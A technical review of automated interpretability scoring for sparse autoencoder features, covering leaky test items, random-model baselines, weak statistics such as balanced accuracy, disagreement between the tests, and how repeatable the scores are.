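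Steering strength is the easiest cause to check, by trying several strengths and discarding incoherent text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got similar scores at higher target divergences, which suggests that weak steering wasn't their main problem. Weak steering is much harder to rule out for the neuron results of Puri and colleagues and the low success rates on Pythia-70M.

A judge can miss a real effect because there is too little text. Suppose steering raises the chance that a continuation mentions a concept from 2% to 6%. There would still be a 48% chance that none of 12 steered texts mentioned it, in which case even a perfect judge would find nothing. Scoring the token probabilities directly has the advantage that the change would still be visible. Recording them alongside the judge's verdicts, for two explanations of each feature and at several steering strengths, would help considerably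 in separating the four causes, but none of these studies did all of that.

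## What can a high score fail to show?

An explanation can score high on detection or fuzzing when the test items reveal the answers, when the feature comes from a network that has learned nothing, or when the explanation is far too broad.

### Items that give away the answer

In fuzzing, the scorer is supposed to compare the marked tokens with the explanation. Chen found that a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text does better than the language models on many stored test items. The rule answers "yes" if the middle token of the passage is marked and "no" otherwise. On 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the scorers, nearly all of them Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838.

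The rule works because of how Neuronpedia's software built the items. Each run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages. The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91% of them. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, and these nearly always include the middle token. In the non-activating passages, it picks the positions to mark with a random number generator that it resets first, so the marks land on the same few positions every time and almost never on the middle token.

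The number of marks is a second cue. In a non-activating passage, the software marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating passage, rounded up. In activating passages, it marks only the tokens with stronger activations, so these passages have fewer marks, an average of 1.9 compared with 3.6 in non-activating passages. A rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969.

Chen also derives the most that any rule of this kind can score:

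highest balanced accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the marks differ between the two groups of passages. For the number of marks, it is half the sum of the differences between the two rows of a table like this invented one:

| Marks in the passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Non-activating passages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

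The differences are 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.90, so TV is 0.90 and the highest possible score is 0.95. The rule "yes, unless there are four marks" achieves this score by accepting 90% of the activating passages and rejecting all the non-activating ones. If the two rows were identical, TV would be 0 and no rule based on the number of marks could beat guessing.

A possible remedy is to copy the marks in each non-activating passage from a random activating passage of the same length. Chen derived this design but did not build or test it. It would remove the cues in the marks, but not every cue in the text. For example, if "stop" is marked in three of five passages and unrelated words are marked in the other two, a scorer can guess which three belong together without any explanation.

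Changes to the software have tended to shift the cues without removing them. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere. On these, the middle-token rule scores only 0.552, but the mark-counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models (on just 27 runs, covering 12 features). EleutherAI's current delphi library doesn't centre its passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating passage. Answering "yes" whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978. SAEBench avoids this problem because its detection test has no marks.

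Chen also found a different leak in delphi. For every feature examined, 10 of the 50 activating test passages were among those already given to the explainer. An explanation that merely describes those passages therefore gets some credit.

The 0.979 figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the marks in non-activating passages are placed at random instead, the middle-token rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The mark-counting result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where those marks fall.

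The language models also may not have used a cue that a rule can exploit. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the items where the middle-token cue points to the wrong answer, only 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with no mark in the middle and rejected all five non-activating passages that had one, so they don't seem to have followed the cue. It is harder to rule out that they used the number of marks. Scorers did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better (a Spearman correlation of about 0.3), but that could be because some features have sharper activations than others.

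The most direct check is to replace each explanation with one written for another feature. When Paulo and colleagues did this, the median fuzzing score fell to 0.51, as it did in detection. A scorer that relied only on the marks would have scored the same as before. However, their items were not Neuronpedia's, and swapping can't rule out a scorer that uses both the marks and the explanation. Such a scorer might reject everything when the explanation plainly doesn't fit, but rely on the marks when it partly fits. Its score would fall to 0.5 with the wrong explanations and still be inflated with vague ones.

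If the cues inflated every feature's score equally, features could still be compared with each other. Chen tested this with simulation, using a commercial model called Jev that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred passages and again on passages cut at random offsets. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the second set also had longer passages and a different mix of passages. The features ranked similarly in both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. By a criterion fixed in advance, the test did not show that the cue distorted the ranking.

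This is only mildly reassuring, because the test didn't involve fuzzing and could have missed a smaller distortion. On artificial data, the criterion detected a distortion only once the cue's weight in the scores reached 0.6. A separate comparison of rival explanations for the same feature was too noisy to be conclusive.

Training a scorer on such items is riskier than prompting one. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, given the feature's explanation. The same model trained without explanations reached 83% of that score on new features. On passages cut at random offsets, the model trained with explanations lost 63% of its score. It had mostly learned how Neuronpedia cuts its passages and what activating tokens tend to look like.

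### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Even when the scorer uses the explanation properly, a high score may belong to a feature of no interest. Paulo and colleagues tested this by explaining the features of an autoencoder with random weights. The median scores were 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, a little above chance and far below the 0.76 and 0.74 of trained autoencoders. So the autoencoder has to learn something for its features to score well. The underlying language model was trained in both cases, though.

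Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. One version had the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

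With the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the detection results were similar. The exception was a control that scored near chance. It kept the model's trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so two occurrences of "dog" had different vectors.

The control suggests why the others do so well. A random network still receives the same vector each time a given token, such as "papers", appears. Traces of that vector survive the random layers, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the token. In the untrained version of the largest model, Heap and colleagues show a feature whose strongest activations are all on "papers". Such a feature is easy to explain and to score, since the scorer only has to look for a word that random passages seldom contain.

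They measured how far each feature depends on a single token using entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is split evenly among four words has ln 4, or about 1.4. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. It tended to stay lower in the random ones, and the features with high entropy there usually had poor scores. Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and high scores. There is a real difference between the models, then, but it disappears when researchers average fuzzing scores over 100 features.

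Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders have found what a model has learned. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find it. The scores of trained and random models also don't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than random versions of the large ones. The paper also cites work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in which automated scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. Heap's team replies that chess is a poor guide to language, where most concepts are rare and suit a sparse method.

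Another objection is that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attributes this view to several interpretability researchers. The account is second-hand, but it fits the weakness of random negatives, which let a single-word feature score as well as a subtle one. Harder negatives might not help, though. If a feature is active on "papers" wherever the word occurs, no non-activating passage contains it, and the explanation "the word 'papers'" still scores perfectly. Harder negatives would mainly lower the scores of features that depend on context, which a trained model is more likely to have, so the random model could score higher than the trained one.

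A better reply is that the scores are right, because "The word 'papers'" is an accurate explanation of that feature and a test that gave it a low score would be faulty. Detection and fuzzing score explanations, so it is a mistake to treat their average as a measure of how much an autoencoder reveals about a model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a related doubt about the autoencoder's own training. They used trained language models but held part of the autoencoder at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder directions at random. Another let them move, but only while their cosine similarity to a random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder at random and learned only the decoder and activation thresholds. In the paper's headline comparison, these baselines scored 0.87 for automated interpretability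 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90, with one training run of each.

Some of these baselines are not fully random. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in size, so the decoder still has plenty of room to learn. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, also trains freely in the first two versions. Detection and fuzzing depend only on when a feature is active, so they can't be expected to reveal a poor decoder direction. The baselines also matched ordinary autoencoders at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which is more awkward for the autoencoders because the decoder direction does matter there.

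### Explanations that are too broad

An explanation can also score well while covering far more text than the feature does. How well a test detects this depends partly on the statistic used to summarise the answers. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) devised two checks for such statistics. Both start with labels marking the inputs that contain the concept in a correct explanation. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A reliable statistic should fall in both tests.

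For a feature that is active in 0.1% of passages, and an explanation that starts out perfect, their formulas give these scores:

| Statistic | Perfect explanation | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls when either does. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-activating passages rejected, and it changes little when the number of accepted passages doubles. The extra passages are only 0.1% of all passages, so accepting them lowers the share rejected from 1 to 0.999 and balanced accuracy by 0.0005, even though half of the accepted passages are now wrong.

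Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 statistics on idealised neurons and on real ones from image and language models. To pass, a statistic had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs that are both accepted and activating, divided by the number that are either) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual summaries of detection, fuzzing and embedding scoring, both failed the extra-labels test. Pearson correlation also failed it when computed on the mixture of top and random inputs that simulation scoring usually uses.

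A real explanation that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all dogs instead of one breed, rather than random ones. The researchers therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, replacing each class with the next broader category in a dictionary of concepts. They call the results essentially identical, which slightly overstates the similarity for balanced accuracy. That metric detected none of the random additions but 65% of the real broader categories, still well short of 90%.

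The weakness also matters less when the competing explanations are about different things. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts and measured how reliably each statistic scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation did best at 0.88, while balanced accuracy reached 0.80, just below F1 at 0.81. Most of the incorrect explanations in that experiment must have been plainly wrong. But balanced accuracy on random passages is of little use when two explanations of one feature differ in breadth, like "stop" and "'stop' after 'don't'".

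Reporting F1 instead doesn't solve the problem if the sample stays the same. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of activating passages and 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925. On 100 passages of each kind, its precision is 90/95, or 0.95, and its F1 is 0.92. But if the feature is active in only one passage in 1,000, that sample has 500 times too many activating passages. The precision on ordinary text is

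precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of passages that activate the feature, R is recall, and F is the share of the other passages that the scorer accepts. Here that gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%, and F1 would be 0.035.

Even if the scorer wrongly accepts none of 100 random negatives, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and precision on ordinary text could then be about 3%. A precision of 50% requires a rate below 0.09%. Confirming this would take around 3,300 random passages with no false alarms. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama, this would cost about $19,000 per 100,000 features, as much as the token-by-token simulation that detection was meant to replace.

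Testing on hard negatives finds false alarms with less effort, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary text. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can oversample some inputs if they then weight each passage to reflect how common its kind is.

Low precision can come from the scorer's errors rather than the explanation's. If the scorer misreads 5% of passages whatever the explanation, a perfect explanation would also have a precision of 1.8%. Running the scorer on features whose correct explanation is known, such as those that are active on one word wherever it occurs, would show how many of the errors come from the scorer.

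### Controls to report with a score

Chen proposes reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the explanations. A score would count as evidence only if it beats that rule and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. Requiring a score to beat the rule is stricter than necessary to show that the scorer read the explanation. A scorer that gets 0.84 with the right explanations and 0.51 with the wrong ones has clearly used them, even if a rule that counts marks gets 0.97. But the 0.84 is then hard to interpret, so both the rule's score and the shuffled score are worth reporting. The rule needs no calls to a language model, and shuffling can be done on a sample of the features.

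Claims about what a model has learned need a comparison with a random network. An autoencoder with random weights needs no training but is easy to beat. A randomised language model is a tougher comparison, but it needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card for each autoencoder, which is reasonable for a paper that compares architectures but excessive for someone checking a few explanations. Entropy takes almost no extra work to compute because the activations are already saved, and reporting scores separately for low- and high-entropy features would keep single-word features from inflating the average.

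The same kind of control can reveal a bad statistic. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses it to test scores for autoencoders on image models, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One score, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Another was nearly the same across all three conditions.

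To show whether an explanation has the right breadth, researchers should report recall and the false-alarm rate separately instead of a single balanced accuracy, along with the number and source of the negatives. A reader who also knows what share of text activates the feature can then work out the precision. Researchers should also check that none of the scored passages were given to the explainer.

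## How often do the tests rank explanations differently?

Any two of the tests that predict activation rank a random pair of explanations in opposite orders roughly 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the tests. This is an estimate from published correlations between scores. When researchers compare ways of writing explanations, the tests usually agree on large differences in quality but often disagree on small ones.

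### Five tests on 800 explanations

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations by simulation, fuzzing, detection, embedding and surprisal. The features came from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores, with the tests that rank explanations most similarly placed next to each other.

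| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 1 | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 1 |

When the tests are ordered as simulation, fuzzing, detection, embedding and surprisal, neighbouring tests correlate at 0.71 or more. The correlation falls the further apart two tests are, reaching 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. Simulation and fuzzing form a token-level cluster, since both depend on whether the explanation picks out the tokens where the feature is active. Embedding and surprisal form a passage-level cluster, since both depend mostly on whether the explanation and the passage share a topic. Detection falls between the clusters. Its scorer judges whole passages but, as a language model, can also check the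 wording.

Detection links the clusters. If fuzzing and embedding scores were related only through detection, their correlation would be about 0.73 × 0.71 = 0.52. It is actually 0.41, so among explanations with the same detection score, those with higher fuzzing scores tend to have slightly lower embedding scores (a partial correlation of about −0.2). One possible reason is that a short explanation has room to describe the token or the topic, but not both.

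In Paulo and colleagues' correlation matrix, simulation correlates least with the other tests, although they say surprisal does. Simulation's average correlation with the other four tests is about 0.4, compared with almost 0.5 for surprisal and over 0.6 for detection. Detection is therefore the best single substitute for the whole set, though it isn't necessarily the most accurate test. Intervention scoring is missing from the matrix because the researchers compared it with fuzzing using two different explanations of each feature.

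The pattern doesn't depend on the use of ranks, because Pearson correlations for the same scores differ from the rank correlations by at most 0.02. It does depend slightly on the scorer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator on 100 features, simulation's correlation with each of the other tests rose by 0.06 to 0.08. A stronger simulator therefore slightly reduces the disagreement between simulation and the passage-level tests, but most of it remains.

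Older results only partly agree with the matrix. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI averaged each explanation's detection and fuzzing scores and found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between this average and the simulation score. The later matrix implies a similar figure, 0.64, if detection and fuzzing scores have equal variance. But the same post reports that fuzzing and detection scores were uncorrelated for explanations written from random samples of activating passages, whereas the matrix gives a correlation of 0.73.

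EleutherAI suspected that the negative items in fuzzing caused the problem, because its scorer could not recognise them as wrongly marked. That would also explain why the problem appeared with explanations from random samples but not with explanations from the strongest passages. Explanations from the strongest passages differ in how many of the weaker activations they cover, which raises or lowers both scores together. Explanations from random samples mostly cover the whole range, so the remaining differences in their scores come largely from the negative items, which the two tests construct differently. The correlation was higher after fuzzing's negatives changed, but the scorer and the features had changed too.

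### From correlations to reversed pairs

A Spearman correlation of 0.73 sounds high, but it doesn't say how often two tests disagree. Another measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, does. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* defines it, each pair of items counts as 1 if both rankings put it in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and tau is the average over all pairs. If D is the share of reversed pairs and there are no ties, then

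τ = (1 − D) − D = 1 − 2D

If one test ranks four explanations 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, one of the six pairs is reversed, so D is 0.17 and tau is 0.67. The Spearman correlation is 0.8.

Paulo and colleagues don't report tau, but it is possible to estimate D from their Spearman correlations by assuming that each pair of scores follows a bivariate normal distribution. Plotted against each other, the scores would then form an elliptical cloud. (Stretching either scale doesn't matter, because it leaves the ranks unchanged.) Two standard formulas give the estimate, where ρ is the Spearman correlation, r is the Pearson correlation of the normal distribution, and angles are in radians:

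r = 2 sin(πρ / 6)

D = 1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

For fuzzing and detection, ρ is 0.73, so r = 2 sin(0.382) = 0.746. The arcsine of 0.746 is 0.842, and dividing by π gives 0.268. D is therefore 0.5 − 0.268 = 0.232, or about 23%. The same steps give the other estimates:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 22% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| Fuzzing | | 23% | 36% | 40% |
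| Detection | | | 24% | 28% |
| Embedding | | | | 20% |

Two unrelated rankings would reverse 50% of pairs, and simulation and surprisal disagree on only slightly fewer. Among the 45 pairs that ten explanations form, fuzzing and detection would disagree on about 10, and simulation and embedding on about 18.

The real figures could differ by a few points because actual scores have upper and lower limits and sometimes tie. The estimates also include reversals due to noise within each test, which would occur even if both tests measured the same thing.

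Many of the reversed pairs must also have nearly equal scores, where the order matters little. A wide gap on one test makes a reversal on another less likely, but how much less depends on the other test. In the main experiments of Paulo and colleagues, a quarter of explanations scored above 0.86 in fuzzing and a quarter below 0.67. Under the same normal assumption, detection would reverse two explanations at those quartiles about 14% of the time. Embedding scoring would reverse two explanations at the simulation quartiles about 39% of the time, so even a large lead in simulation is a poor guide to which explanation will have the higher embedding score.

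### Four disagreements and their causes

Paulo and colleagues examine four explanations that scored well on one test and badly on another. The table gives shortened versions of the explanations. Chance-level scores are 0 for simulation and 0.5 for the other tests.

| Feature | Explanation | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, feature 2 | Verbs linking a subject to more information, often in a formal tone | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
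| Layer 8, feature 281 | URLs that contain query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Layer 24, feature 8 | Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
| Layer 16, feature 10 | Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

The explanation about linking verbs names the right kind of token but is vague about the context. The feature is active on "is needed" in a sentence that begins "This is needed because". In fuzzing, those words are marked for the scorer, and they fit the explanation. In detection, the scorer judges the whole passage, and nearly every English passage contains a linking verb. It rejected the "This is needed because" sentence but accepted one about a neuroscientist's description of brain research, where the feature is zero.

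The explanation about URLs doesn't specify which part of a URL activates the feature. Suppose a passage of 32 tokens contains a URL of 12 tokens, and the feature is equally active on two of them. A simulator that predicts activity on the whole URL gets a correlation of only 0.33, although it has found the right part of the passage. In fuzzing, the scorer accepts a few marked tokens inside a URL and rejects marked ordinary words in other passages. Fuzzing and simulation scores correlate more closely than those of almost any other pair of tests, but they can differ here because only fuzzing supplies the candidate tokens.

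The last two cases appeared earlier, under embedding scoring. A simulator can use the explanation about logical operators to find the token "plus", but the explanation has little in common with the topics of the passages.

The explanation about movement matches the topic of most activating passages, but it covers so many verbs, prepositions and adverbs that the simulator couldn't predict which ones would activate the feature. In a passage about having three months to close down, the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on a later "to", but missed the activation in "to close down".

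In three of the four cases, the low score reflects a real fault in the explanation: a vague context, an unspecified part of a URL, or far too many candidate words. In the fourth, "plus", it mostly reflects the limits of embedding models. Someone who always trusted the lower of two scores would have caught the three faults but would also have rejected a usable explanation. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they don't show how often that rule would work in general.

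The tests sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature with five nearly identical explanations, each from a different random draw of passages. All five scored 0.65 in detection, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

### Selecting the best features by one score

Researchers often use a score to pick a small set of well-explained features. That set's average score on another test depends on how strongly the two tests' scores correlate. Under the normal assumption, the top 10% of explanations by simulation score would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on detection, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.44 with simulation. They would average about 0.5 above the mean on embedding scoring, which has a correlation of 0.28.

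Puri and colleagues tried this kind of selection and found less improvement than those figures suggest. They took explanations that another group had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the 10% with the highest simulation scores. These scored only slightly higher than the full sample on clarity (whether texts written from the explanation activate the neuron) and responsiveness (whether texts with the concept activate it more strongly than other texts). They scored lower on purity (whether the strongest activations belong to the concept).

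This may be partly due to how the explanations were produced. The other group had fine-tuned its explainer on descriptions it had selected for high simulation scores. Puri and colleagues think this made the explanations better on clarity, which is more similar to simulation, but worse on responsiveness and purity. When they wrote their own explanations for the selected neurons, clarity fell slightly, while responsiveness and purity rose considerably.

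That experiment used neurons instead of autoencoder features, and none of its three measures appears in the matrix, so it doesn't contradict the correlations of Paulo and colleagues. But it suggests that the correlations may not hold once someone optimises an explainer for one of the scores. The 800 explanations in the matrix came from a prompted model that had not been optimised this way.

### Rival explanations of the same feature

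The correlations in the matrix compare explanations of different features, so they reflect both how easy each feature is to explain and how well the explainer has explained it. A feature that is active only on the word "papers" will probably get high scores from every token-level test, even if its explanation is clumsy. Two tests could both give easy features higher scores and still rank two explanations of the same feature differently.

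Ranking rival explanations of one feature is harder because they tend to be more alike. Chen scored 105 explanations of 49 features by simulation, about two per feature. The top-scoring explanation differed between two halves of the same test set for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as it differed between two test sets constructed in different ways. Because the results of a single test vary this much, we can't learn much about individual explanations by comparing tests.

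The clearest evidence comes from comparing methods of writing explanations, because averaging over many features reduces the noise. Paulo and colleagues compared four explainers, and the table gives each explainer's median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
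| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The smallest model ranks last on all four tests. Llama 70B ranks first in fuzzing, Claude in detection, and the human in embedding and simulation. The differences between the top scores in fuzzing and detection are only 0.01, so those two tests barely separate the three best explainers. Simulation separates the human explanations from the rest much more clearly.

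Embedding and simulation scores correlate at only 0.28 across features, yet human explanations score better on both. Two tests can therefore agree on which method is better even when they agree only weakly on individual features. A method can improve the description of both topic and token, and averaging removes the differences between features that make the two scores diverge. However, the human explanations cover only 100 features, as do all the simulation scores, so some of the human lead in embedding scores could come from which features the person explained.

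Changing the passages that the explainer sees can reverse how the tests rank explanations. Explanations written from only the strongest passages score worse in fuzzing and detection than those written from the whole range, but better in embedding. Paulo and colleagues also tested a third method, which picks randomly from all passages that activate the feature. It nearly matched the best method in fuzzing (0.76 against 0.77) and equalled it in detection (0.74), but came last in embedding, at 0.66 against 0.70 for the strongest passages.

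This is probably because explanations written from the strongest passages name one clear topic, which suits embedding scoring. The reversal divides the tests as the matrix does, except that detection agrees with fuzzing here. The differences are only a few hundredths, far smaller than those between individual explanations, so they matter for choosing a method but hardly at all for judging any one explanation.

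Tests of activation and steering can also favour different methods, as they did when Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared activation-based with output-based explanations. Those tests measure different parts of a feature's behaviour, so their rankings need not agree.

### Six measures of three methods

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) used six measures to compare three ways of describing features. One is a structured language modelled on the patterns programmers use to search text, in which `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means a time followed by the exact text "p.m.". The other two produce ordinary sentences. For "max-acts", the explainer reads 20 strongly activating passages with the active tokens marked, and for "token-act-pair" it reads five passages as lists of tokens with their activation values.

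The table gives the average scores for features of Gemma 2 2B from an autoencoder with 65,000 features. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the descriptions.

| Method | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-acts | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Semantic regex | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Token-act-pair | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

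Boggust and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller Gemma autoencoder and on one for GPT-2. Max-acts came first in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and the exception is the clarity column above. The measures therefore agree almost completely about the best method.

Clarity and purity give different rankings for second place. On all three autoencoders, semantic regexes scored far above token-act-pair in clarity and clearly below it in purity. A researcher who used only one of these measures would find the structured language either much better than token-act-pair or worse, depending on which one they chose.

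The regexes may be too narrow. As Boggust and colleagues point out, a narrow description can score well on clarity because the texts written from it still activate the feature. It should score worse on measures that use existing passages, because it misses some that activate the feature. The regexes are also short, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts. But narrowness should lower detection scores too, and the regexes scored slightly higher than token-act-pair on detection for all three autoencoders. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o mini sometimes misread the structured language, having learned it from only a brief description.

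The order also changed with the model. The researchers ran the comparison on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer, then repeated it with the more capable GPT-4o in both roles.

| Measure | Regex, GPT-4o mini | Token-act-pair, GPT-4o mini | Regex, GPT-4o | Token-act-pair, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
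| Responsiveness | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The regexes led on all three measures with GPT-4o mini but trailed on all three with GPT-4o. Boggust and colleagues describe the relative differences as nearly identical for the two models. That is reasonable for detection and fuzzing, where a gap of 0.01 could be chance, but harder to defend for responsiveness, where token-act-pair went from just behind the regexes to 0.06 ahead. With 520 features, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o replaced both the explainer and the scorer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change came from better explanations or different scoring.

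The choice of test also affects comparisons between autoencoders. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the differences were mostly small and changed direction from one measure to another. The largest difference was between a standard autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges its features in nested groups. The Matryoshka features scored 0.44 standard deviations lower in simulation, 0.10 lower in purity and 0.01 higher in fuzzing. The 0.01 difference is too small to count as a reversal, but the two designs would look equal on fuzzing alone, while the standard autoencoder would look moderately better on simulation alone.

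## Would the same test give the same ranking twice?

Detection should rank features in nearly the same order when repeated on new passages if it uses 200 passages per feature, but the order changes a good deal with only 20. Choosing the better of two explanations of the same feature takes more passages than most studies use. These are estimates because the main experiment on repeatability used short tests and altered some of them.

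### How noise lowers a correlation

A test whose scores change from one run to the next will also disagree with other tests, including any that measure exactly the same thing. How much depends on each test's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If the tests' errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

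If two tests measure the same quality, their true correlation is 1, but with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 their expected observed correlation is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, so at reliabilities like these, noise alone could explain the disagreement between the two tests.

Noise is much less likely to explain the correlation of 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. By the same formula, a test's reliability is at least the square of its correlation with any other test. Simulation correlates at 0.75 with fuzzing, and surprisal at 0.79 with embedding scoring. If simulation and surprisal measured the same thing, their correlation would be at least 0.75 × 0.79 = 0.59. The tests probably shared passages, which would make their errors partly dependent and the true minimum lower, but 0.15 is far below 0.59.

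### Changing one step at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability by scoring the same features repeatedly and changing one part of the process each time. They took roughly 250 features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. They varied four things:

- the corpus (the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub)
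- the random draw of passages (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases)

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between features and 0.05 between repeated tests of the same feature, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. An ICC near 0 means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two random features. The researchers count an ICC below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or above as good. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

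| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |

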